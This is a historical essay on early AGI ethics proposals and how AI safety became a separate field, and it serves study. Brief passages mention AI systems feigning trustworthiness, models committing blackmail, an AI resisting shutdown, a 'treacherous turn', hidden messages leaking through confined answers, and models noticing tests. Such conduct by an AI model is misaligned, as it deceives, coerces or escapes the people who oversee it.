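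Mutual surveillance would let the public watch an AGI laboratory without giving everyone its code. But people who can see an abuse may be powerless to stop it. In *Privacy and Power*, the security expert Bruce Schneier warns that mutual disclosure has a "glossy appeal" but only appears to solve the loss of privacy. A citizen who can watch the police still cannot arrest them. In Futurismic's *David Brin talks sousveillance* (2011), Goertzel told Brin, a writer who had argued for mutual transparency, that it could lead to endless spying with no privacy at all, or to companies forcing their employees to watch each other.

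Watching an AI laboratory also requires understanding its work. A camera would show engineers at their desks, but not what their model had learned.

### The AGI Nanny

Goertzel also considered a remedy that would concentrate power instead of spreading it. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, imagines an AGI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a great many robots. It would prevent the development of dangerous technology and hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. By then people might have learned how to build such an AI well. He gave five premises:

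1. Nobody can practically halt the advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor this and prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny is much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that would probably be good for humanity.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable.

The most disputed premise is that the Nanny is easier to build. According to *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Salamon suggested that making one safe would require solving most of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel answered that the Nanny would not radically redesign itself, so its designers could avoid the very hard problem of keeping its goals stable through such a redesign.

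The Nanny's goals would still have to be specified. Goertzel wanted it to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. To do this, it would have to work out what people would want if they knew more, which is part of CEV. He also wanted it to protect its original goals while staying open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood them. He conceded that it might misunderstand this instruction too, but argued that the plan only had to be better than the alternatives.

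Somebody would also have to put the Nanny in charge. Goertzel thought one group might install it without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments might install it together, if they cooperated far more closely than they did in 2011. He expected such cooperation to become much easier once leaders understood the dangers. But governments that could agree to hand over control of the world's technology could probably also agree to slow AGI down, which might make the Nanny unnecessary.

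### Building sooner, while computers are slow

Goertzel and Pitt also proposed gaining time by beginning serious work on AGI immediately. Computers and programming tools keep improving, so the same ideas produce slower progress today than in ten years. An early start would give researchers longer to study each stage and revise their ethical theories. If they waited, people with less concern for ethics might use much faster computers to rush ahead.

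Suppose an AGI project needs 100 units of computing. One unit a year is available for the first two years, and the amount doubles every two years after that. A project that starts at once takes about 11 years. One that starts ten years later begins with 32 units a year and takes about two and a half years. The early start brings AGI forward by only about 16 months but gives researchers more than four times as long to study the systems while they develop.

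The argument has several hidden premises:

- AGI research does not itself speed up the improvement of computers. If early successes attract investors and computing power doubles every year from the fifth year on, the early project finishes in its ninth year.
- Lack of computing power, rather than lack of ideas, is what holds AGI back.
- Lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. The second half of the work takes about two years in the early project and one in the late project, so most of the extra time comes while the systems are still weak.
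- Researchers use the extra time to work on ethics.
- Careful developers stay ahead. If they publish their code, as OpenCog did, less careful ones can pick it up later and run it on faster machines.

The premise about investment now looks the weakest. AI's success has drawn enormous sums into specialised chips and data centres, which make the next systems faster to build. Starting early may still have given researchers worthwhile experience, but they could not count on hardware improving independently of progress in AI.

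### Would governments hold AGI back?

Goertzel and Pitt thought it very unlikely that governments would ban AGI or slow it down. This would remain true, they argued, even after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinced the public and politicians that human-level AGI was close. They gave these reasons:

- AI is too profitable and too useful to armies for governments to give up.
- Nobody can draw a clear legal line between AGI research and ordinary AI.
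- If one country stopped, others would speed up to gain an advantage.
- A secret AGI project is much harder to detect than a nuclear test.
- A ban that failed could leave the work to countries that cared less about safety.

The Singularity Institute shared some of this pessimism. In their dialogue, Muehlhauser and Goertzel agreed that humanity was unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily.

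No major government has banned AGI research, so the forecast has been right about a ban but less accurate about regulation. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California passed a law on the most advanced models, SB 53, in 2025. Lawmakers avoided having to define AGI by setting thresholds for the number of calculations used to train a model. The European threshold, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risks, is 10²⁵ operations, and California's is 10²⁶. The measure is crude, because a more efficient training method could produce an equally dangerous model below the threshold. Detection has also turned out to be less hopeless than forecast, since companies train the leading models in huge data centres that are difficult to hide.

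Goertzel and Pitt imagined worried politicians on one side and eager developers on the other, but in 2026 many developers themselves asked for restraint. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which asked the United States government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September and outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

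| Measure | What it involves | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the market | Enacted |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Enacted |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | The United States would back international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development | Requested |
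| Amodei's plan | Mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next | Proposed |

The enacted laws govern how companies manage risk, but they do not limit how fast companies build new models. Amodei's plan would come closer to doing so, although he opposes a general pause. He suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. If that were added to a six-month development cycle, each new model would take eight or nine months.

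The plan has opponents in government. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford evaluators and delays more easily than a new competitor. But a rule that benefits a company can also make the public safer, so Congress would have to judge each measure by its effects.

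Rivalry between countries remains the strongest part of Goertzel and Pitt's forecast. If only American laboratories waited, Chinese developers, whose open models are already just months behind, would have time to catch up. The employees who signed the letter asked for an international effort, but governments have not yet agreed on one.

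## Why these positions lost influence and how the fields divided

AGI-12, at Oxford in December 2012, was the last AGI conference of the period to give much room to proposals for benevolent machines. Within five years, a field called AI safety had its own funders, institutes and research agendas, and Waser, Hall, Hibbard and Goertzel played little part in it.

### The Oxford meetings of 2012

AGI-12 shared its venue and most of its audience with a new conference, AGI-Impacts, on 10 and 11 December. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford hosted both. PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)* lists four organisers, all from Oxford: Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom, Vincent Müller and Anders Sandberg. Daniel Dewey, who had presented "Learning What to Value" at AGI-11, helped with the arrangements. Goertzel is not listed but later recalled organising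 the meeting with Bostrom, and Müller credits the AGI community with proposing to link the two conferences.

Müller reports in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* that about 150 people attended AGI-12 and that the vast majority also went to AGI-Impacts. The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after double-blind review. Eight of those papers and Omohundro's keynote appeared in a special volume of the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* in 2014. The call for papers had covered the effects of AGI in general, but most authors wrote about its dangers, so Müller dropped "impacts" from the volume's title.

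Researchers outside the Singularity Institute were still well represented. Five of the nine papers dealt with ways to make general AI safe or ethical. Three of these presented designs or arguments from outside the Institute: Goertzel's GOLEM, Kornai's argument from reason, and Potapov and Rodionov's plan for learning from mature agents. The other two were critical surveys by Roman Yampolskiy and Miles Brundage.

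The volume also shows the subject becoming more academic. None of its papers used the word "singularity" for the future of AI, and Müller considered the term discredited among scholars. He worried that work on machines nobody had yet built could end up closer to theology than to science. People who wanted to discuss the risks of AGI now had their own conference and journal volume, which may be partly why AGI-13 had so little on the subject eight months later.

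### Safety engineering instead of machine ethics

Critics had meanwhile begun to argue that making machines moral was the wrong way to make them safe. In 2011 Yampolskiy gave a conference paper with the subtitle "Why machine ethics is a wrong approach", which Yampolskiy and Fox then expanded. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Most work in machine ethics is about which ethical theory to program into machines of human intelligence or less.
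2. A machine that reaches roughly human ability will probably soon go beyond it.
3. A superhuman machine can get round any rule that limits its behaviour, and it will face situations that nobody tested.
4. It has no need to fear punishment, and it could pretend to have a trustworthy character.
5. Knowing what people consider right does not give it a motive to do it.
6. Engineers should therefore give it stable goals that cover the whole range of human values, ideally with a proof that it will keep them.

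The fifth premise has held up best. Yampolskiy and Fox pointed out that a machine could pass a "Moral Turing Test" by predicting people's answers to moral questions without being inclined to act on those answers. The language models that called blackmail unethical and then committed it are an example.

The conclusion is weaker because it brings back the problem it was meant to replace. Engineers who want to build in the whole range of human values have to decide what those values are and what to do when they conflict, which are the questions machine ethics studies. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) defends the older field on related grounds, arguing that every ethical theory has bugs, but so does any other set of instructions. It adds that an ethical machine would not reprogram itself to escape its ethics, because doing so would be unethical. The same reasoning implies that a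 machine with a mistaken ethical theory would keep the mistake.

Yampolskiy and Fox also wanted to confine early AGIs and ask them only "safe questions", whose answers people could find without help. In their example, a scientist has designed two possible cures for cancer, each of which takes three years to test. If exactly one works and the scientist picks at random, finding it takes four and a half years on average. Good advice from the AI shortens this to three. The AI cannot introduce a dangerous design of its own, because a person designed both cures, and a one-bit answer leaves little room for a hidden message. But the protection weakens with use, since a thousand such answers could carry about 125 characters of text. Yampolskiy and Fox accepted that confinement would only be a temporary measure.

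They thought research on AGI without careful safety design was unethical, and proposed review boards like those that oversee medical experiments. A board would decide whether a project was narrow AI or might lead to AGI, and could restrict or ban the second kind. This would require a clear line between the two, which Goertzel and Pitt thought nobody could draw. For example, a board in 2018 could easily have classed a program that predicts the next word of a text as narrow AI.

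### Brundage's limits of machine ethics

Brundage, then a doctoral student at Arizona State University, attacked a more modest target in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics* (2014). He asked whether machine ethics could ensure good results for society, and argued that it could not:

1. Ethics itself offers no agreed set of principles that gives the right answer in every case.
2. Any real machine has limited knowledge and computing power.
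3. The world is too complex for a machine to foresee all the effects of its actions.
4. Machine ethics can therefore make good behaviour more likely, but cannot guarantee it.
5. Even a complete technical solution would not be enough to ensure good outcomes for society.

A robot that chooses among ten actions at each of twenty steps illustrates the second premise. It has 10²⁰ possible plans, and comparing them all at a billion per second would take more than 3,000 years. The last step holds because other people also affect the outcome. One delivery company might buy scrupulous robots while its competitor buys cheaper ones without scruples, and only a law would stop the competitor.

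Later researchers have made the point about computing power more precise. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) notes that Brundage had treated it informally, and studies which ethical problems a computer can solve effectively. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) describe a trade-off between how many beings an agent considers and how thoroughly it works out their effects on each other. In a simple version, each further step the agent looks ahead multiplies the work by the number of beings. With a million calculations, it can look six steps ahead for 10 people, three for 100, or two for 1,000. The trade-off applies to people as well as machines, so it is not a reason to prefer human decisions.

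Machine ethicists can accept most of Brundage's argument, because few of them promised a guarantee. *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) treats the aim as making enough gradual progress to improve machines' decisions. It also limits where moral reasoning is useful. A factory system that must stop whenever a person walks in needs good sensors but no moral reasoning. A system that manages every treatment in a hospital has to set priorities between groups of patients, and nobody can write a complete rule for that in advance. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of systems that researchers had built or designed, adds that restricting a machine to one domain makes limited knowledge and computing power less of a problem.

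Cave and colleagues warn that small, systematic errors add up when a single system operates worldwide. A system that makes ten million decisions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong makes a thousand wrong decisions a day, and it might also give very persuasive explanations for them.

This defence of machine ethics depends on giving up the claim that the field could make AGI safe. Machine ethics continued to cover machines with limited jobs, while people who feared machines without such limits looked elsewhere for a solution.

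### Did critics refute the outsiders?

If better arguments drove these positions out, later surveys should name them and explain why they fail. One survey did so in detail. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, assessed most of the proposals from the AGI conferences:

| Proposal | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation through evolution or reason (Hall, Waser, Kornai) | Not workable | An agent does better by seeming cooperative and cheating when it can, and a much stronger one may gain nothing by treating people well |
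| Rewards for making people happy (Hibbard's early plan) | Not workable | It is safe only while people can stop the machine from changing its surroundings against their will |
| AGIs that police each other (Hall, Goertzel and Pitt) | Not enough alone | It fails if most of the AGIs have the same flaw |
| Coherent Blended Volition (Goertzel and Pitt) | Probably easier to compute than CEV | It comes too late in a hard takeoff, and anyone who stood to lose could block a consensus |
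| Human-like designs (Franklin's LIDA, OpenCog) | Among the most promising in the long term | They seem best able to learn human values, though a small difference from people might matter a great deal |
| Value learning (Dewey, Hibbard's later work) | Among the most promising in the long term | It takes account of how complex human values are |

Hall looked for traits that would survive competition among AGIs and also make them more moral. He listed self-interest, long planning horizons, knowledge, an understanding of evolutionary ethics, and guaranteed honesty. He included self-interest because he reasoned that a community cannot reward or punish a machine that wants nothing for itself.

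Sotala and Yampolskiy replied with evidence from psychology. People who feel powerful tend to place less value on those with less power, ignore social norms and feel less distress at others' suffering. This is evidence against the hope that powerful agents naturally stay considerate. It is only moderate evidence about AGIs, however, because neither human cruelty nor human decency is a reliable guide to how machines will behave.

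Hibbard accepted the criticism of his early plan, and in 2012 wrote a note with the title "The error in my 2001 VisFiles column".

Refutation explains part of the decline. It accounts for why the argument from cooperation and the early plan for rewards lost influence, but not for why the human-like designs did, since the survey recommended them. The reviewers were not neutral, since Sotala worked at MIRI and Yampolskiy had already argued against machine ethics.

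### Did deep learning overtake the architectures?

OpenCog and LIDA had separate components for memory, attention and goals, but deep learning produced capable systems without such components. If this is why the positions lost influence, the decline should have begun when neural networks became dominant, and the designers of cognitive architectures should have lost the most influence.

The rise of neural networks came too late to explain why these positions lost influence. A neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin in autumn 2012, but most researchers took years to expect general AI from this method. AGI-13 had dropped ethics from its programme by the summer of 2013. Waser's argument from cooperation and Goertzel's plans for combining human values also faded, even though they did not depend on OpenCog's design.

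Deep learning later similarly weakened the other camp. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 compilation of 323 events in the field's history, records little new activity after 2021 in MIRI's mathematical study of ideal agents. Philosophical and strategic work, including MIRI's, made up 67 per cent of events from 2005 to 2013 and 6 per cent from 2024 to 2026. The first figure is based on only nine events, and the compiler searched recent years more thoroughly, but these flaws alone cannot explain so large a drop.

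Deep learning helps explain why the architectures never regained their influence, but it cannot explain why MIRI's ideas did better than Waser's or Hibbard's between 2013 and 2020, when neither side had a working AGI.

### Money, posts and a community

Another explanation is that money and jobs went to the other side, and the obvious evidence for it is in funding records and careers. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. A single grant to OpenAI made up $30 million of the 2017 total. Open Philanthropy also gave $5.6 million over two years to Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened at Berkeley in 2016.

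The compilation records almost no grants before 2014, so money did not cause the silence at AGI-13. It did help to decide who could hire people afterwards. Several people from the earlier debates found posts:

- Dewey worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and then helped Open Philanthropy choose which safety research to fund.
- Laurent Orseau, co-author of the papers on the delusion box and self-modification, joined DeepMind.
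- Brundage moved to the Future of Humanity Institute and later led policy research at OpenAI. CSPO, a research centre at Arizona State University, lists his 2015 review of Bostrom's book under the title "Taking superintelligence seriously".

Others moved away from the subject. Hall wrote a book on why technological progress had slowed. Arel, who had warned that rewards would turn an AGI against people, co-founded a company that automated spoken orders at restaurants. McDonald's bought the company in 2019.

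Goertzel is an exception because he did raise money. In December 2017 SingularityNET, his project for a decentralised network of AI services, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens, not far below what Open Philanthropy spent on technical safety that year. But the money was for building the network, and it did not create a body of academic researchers working on his ideas about benevolence.

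Careers are ambiguous evidence, because funders tend to hire people whose arguments convince them. Social scientists have therefore studied how the community as a whole worked. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good), the distant future and threats to human survival merged into one community. Web forums, careers advice and forecasting helped hold it together and produce its knowledge. A student could read the argument that AI is dangerous on LessWrong, get advice there on how to help reduce the danger, and apply to a sympathetic funder, but Waser's readers had no such path.

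Funders' preferences may also have mattered. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott found that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how effective altruists understand and justify their giving. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* describes philanthropy in this area as unusually focused on technical rather than social issues. A project to inspect a neural network would suit such a funder better than a plan to raise an AGI in good company or to hold a worldwide discussion of values. These studies explain how one community grew, so they bear only indirectly on why its rivals shrank.

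### Did obscure publication matter?

Much of the outsiders' work appeared in conference proceedings, on personal websites and in small journals. If it lost influence because it was obscure, specialists should have overlooked it, and other work published in the same places should have lost influence too.

Specialists knew of the machine ethics work from the AGI conferences. The corrected reference list for Sotala and Yampolskiy's paper includes eleven works that Goertzel wrote alone or with others, eight by Hibbard and eight by Yudkowsky. Seven of Yudkowsky's eight are listed with a website as the source, so he was mostly not publishing in more prestigious venues than Goertzel and Hibbard.

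Other papers from the AGI conferences remained influential. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) cite Omohundro's drives and Ring and Orseau's work on agents that modify themselves or their observations. They start from the orthogonality thesis and conclude that good goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". Waser's idea that cooperation is useful appears only as an exception, where an agent might change its goals to always honour contracts so that others will trade with it.

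The form of the work probably affected its influence more than where it appeared. Ring and Orseau used the notation of Hutter's AIXI, so other researchers could change an assumption and prove new results. Everitt did this in his doctoral research under Hutter. Mathematicians had much less to extend in Waser's claim that intelligent minds become sociable.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought arguments about the dangers of AI to a large audience, including Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Hall's *Beyond AI* (2007) offered a more hopeful view but reached fewer people.

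### Ideas that survived under other names

Some of the outsiders' ideas may have survived under other names. Showing this would require a chain of citations or people connecting the old work to the new, because two people can come up with the same idea independently.

Hibbard's early plan anticipated reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training of language models on human approval. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on this method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. It traces the method to work on reward models in 2016 and 2017, and nothing in it suggests that the inventors got the idea from Hibbard.

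The line of influence is clearer for value learning. Hibbard built on Dewey's AGI-11 paper, and Dewey then worked at two of the institutions that shaped the new field. But Russell's centre developed its own approach to learning what people want.

The main problems that Everitt and colleagues found in several research agendas of 2014 to 2017 also had counterparts at the AGI conferences:

| Problem in the later agendas | Question | Earlier counterpart |
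|---|---|---|
| Value specification | How can designers give an AGI the right goals? | The dispute between Hibbard and Yudkowsky over smiles |
| Reliability | How can designers make sure it keeps those goals? | Goertzel's GOLEM |
| Corrigibility | Will it let people correct their mistakes? | Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off |
| Safe learning | How can it avoid fatal errors while it learns? | Goertzel and Bugaj's lessons in game worlds |

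In most rows, both sides had worked on the problem, so the outsiders' questions survived better than their answers. AI companies also adopted Goertzel's preferred method of studying early systems, but they did so because they had models to test, not necessarily because he persuaded them.

These positions lost influence for different reasons. Criticism weakened the argument from cooperation, and deep learning superseded the architectures. Funding and a community of trained recruits best explain why the Institute's questions lasted through the intervening years, though having problems that mathematicians could work on also helped.

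### A shared symposium and Goertzel's reply to Bostrom

The fields still overlapped in March 2014, when AAAI held a symposium at Stanford called *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*. Its ten listed papers included Waser's on a safe "seed" self, Loosemore's attack on the frightening scenarios, and Dewey's "Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle". Dewey argued that as learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing their rewards becomes more important and more difficult. AI safety researchers soon took up reward design as a standard problem, but not the symposium's idea of giving machines selves.

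Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared that summer. In a long review with the same main title, Goertzel (2015) wrote that Yudkowsky had already put forward all of the book's big ideas. Goertzel agreed with more of them than his earlier attacks might suggest. He accepted that superintelligence is possible, that it will probably come through self-improvement, and that its course will be hard to predict. He even tended to accept that an AGI with friendly goals would probably abandon them in the end if it could modify itself freely, a large concession from the designer of GOLEM. But he did not accept that this would quite likely end the human race.

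Goertzel's main complaint was still that Bostrom and Yudkowsky inferred what would probably happen from what could happen. The orthogonality thesis, for example, concerns what is possible in principle, and Goertzel noted that thermodynamics also allows a person's head to turn into a three-headed robotic chicken, which nobody worries about. He made the same objection to Bostrom's claim that a "broad spectrum" of agents would seek survival and resources, because nobody knew whether "broad spectrum" meant 90 per cent of them or 0.01 per cent.

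The complaint is fair about the numbers, but the chicken is a poor comparison because physics gives us reason to think it fantastically improbable. Goertzel had no comparable reason to think an indifferent AGI improbable. He only hoped that teaching and experience would shape it well.

He also had a new argument against Omohundro's drives. Suppose one AGI may build any successor it likes, while a competing AGI may build only successors that share its identity and goals. The first has more designs to choose from, so it will probably build the stronger successor. Competition would therefore favour minds that are not attached to their goals. This is a good objection to the claim that goal preservation always helps an agent to win, but it also counts against Goertzel's side, since an AGI that held firmly to kindness would have the same disadvantage.

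Bostrom had warned of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough not to. Goertzel thought researchers could study this experimentally by finding out when weaker AIs turn against their makers. Laboratories now run tests of this kind, although the results are harder to interpret when a model picks up signs that it is being tested.

### New agendas and new institutions

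The new field formed during these exchanges. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. It led to an open letter and $10 million from Elon Musk for research grants. *A genealogy of AI safety* treats the meeting as the field's turning point.

The Future of Life Institute, MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley later produced research agendas, but OpenCog and the other outsiders did not. Everitt and colleagues describe how several of these agendas turned "lofty" questions about AGI into concrete problems in machine learning. In Berkeley's 2017 agenda, the link with AGI had almost disappeared. Researchers could now work on safety without believing that AGI was near, so they could do this work without attending a conference on how to build AGI.

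Machine ethics and AI safety were already separate enough that their researchers needed to be introduced to each other. *Control and Responsible Innovation*, from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, describes workshops the Center held to bring leading people from machine ethics together with value alignment researchers and see how they might collaborate. Machine ethics was by then more than a decade old.

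Researchers disagree about whether machine ethics contains AI safety or the reverse. Arvan's *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (2022) treats controlling AI and aligning its goals as issues within machine ethics. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety tests for AI models, treats machine ethics as one part of AI safety. It uses "machine ethics" for the question of which values a machine should have and "control" for the question of how to put them in. One of its machine-ethics tests mostly measured general ability, since more capable models scored higher on it, but other machine-ethics tests did not. The two fields' subjects overlap, so the line between them is mainly a matter of institutions and habits.

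*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that a discipline's borders influence who counts as an expert and who takes part in public debate, especially once journals, departments and funders adopt them. More than 80 per cent of collaborations on papers stay within either AI safety or AI ethics, a broader field that covers matters such as bias and privacy.

AI safety was itself marginal in universities for a long time. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment work as "very fringe". Alignment has since become a popular subject in computer science departments.

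AI safety's founding institutions have not kept their lead. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and its American counterpart also dropped "Safety" from its name. Of the events that *A genealogy of AI safety* lists for 2024 to 2026, researchers account for 29 per cent, industry for 26 per cent and government for 24 per cent. The genealogy lists Anthropic as the organisation with the most connections.

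The AGI conferences have continued, with the 2025 meeting held in Reykjavik. Goertzel and SingularityNET have also started a separate series, the Beneficial AGI summits, held in Panama City in 2024 and Istanbul in 2025. The summits discuss who should govern AGI and how it could benefit everyone, and they promote the open, decentralised development that Goertzel and Hibbard had defended. At the 2008 conference in Memphis, the organisers had put such questions into a workshop attached to the main conference.
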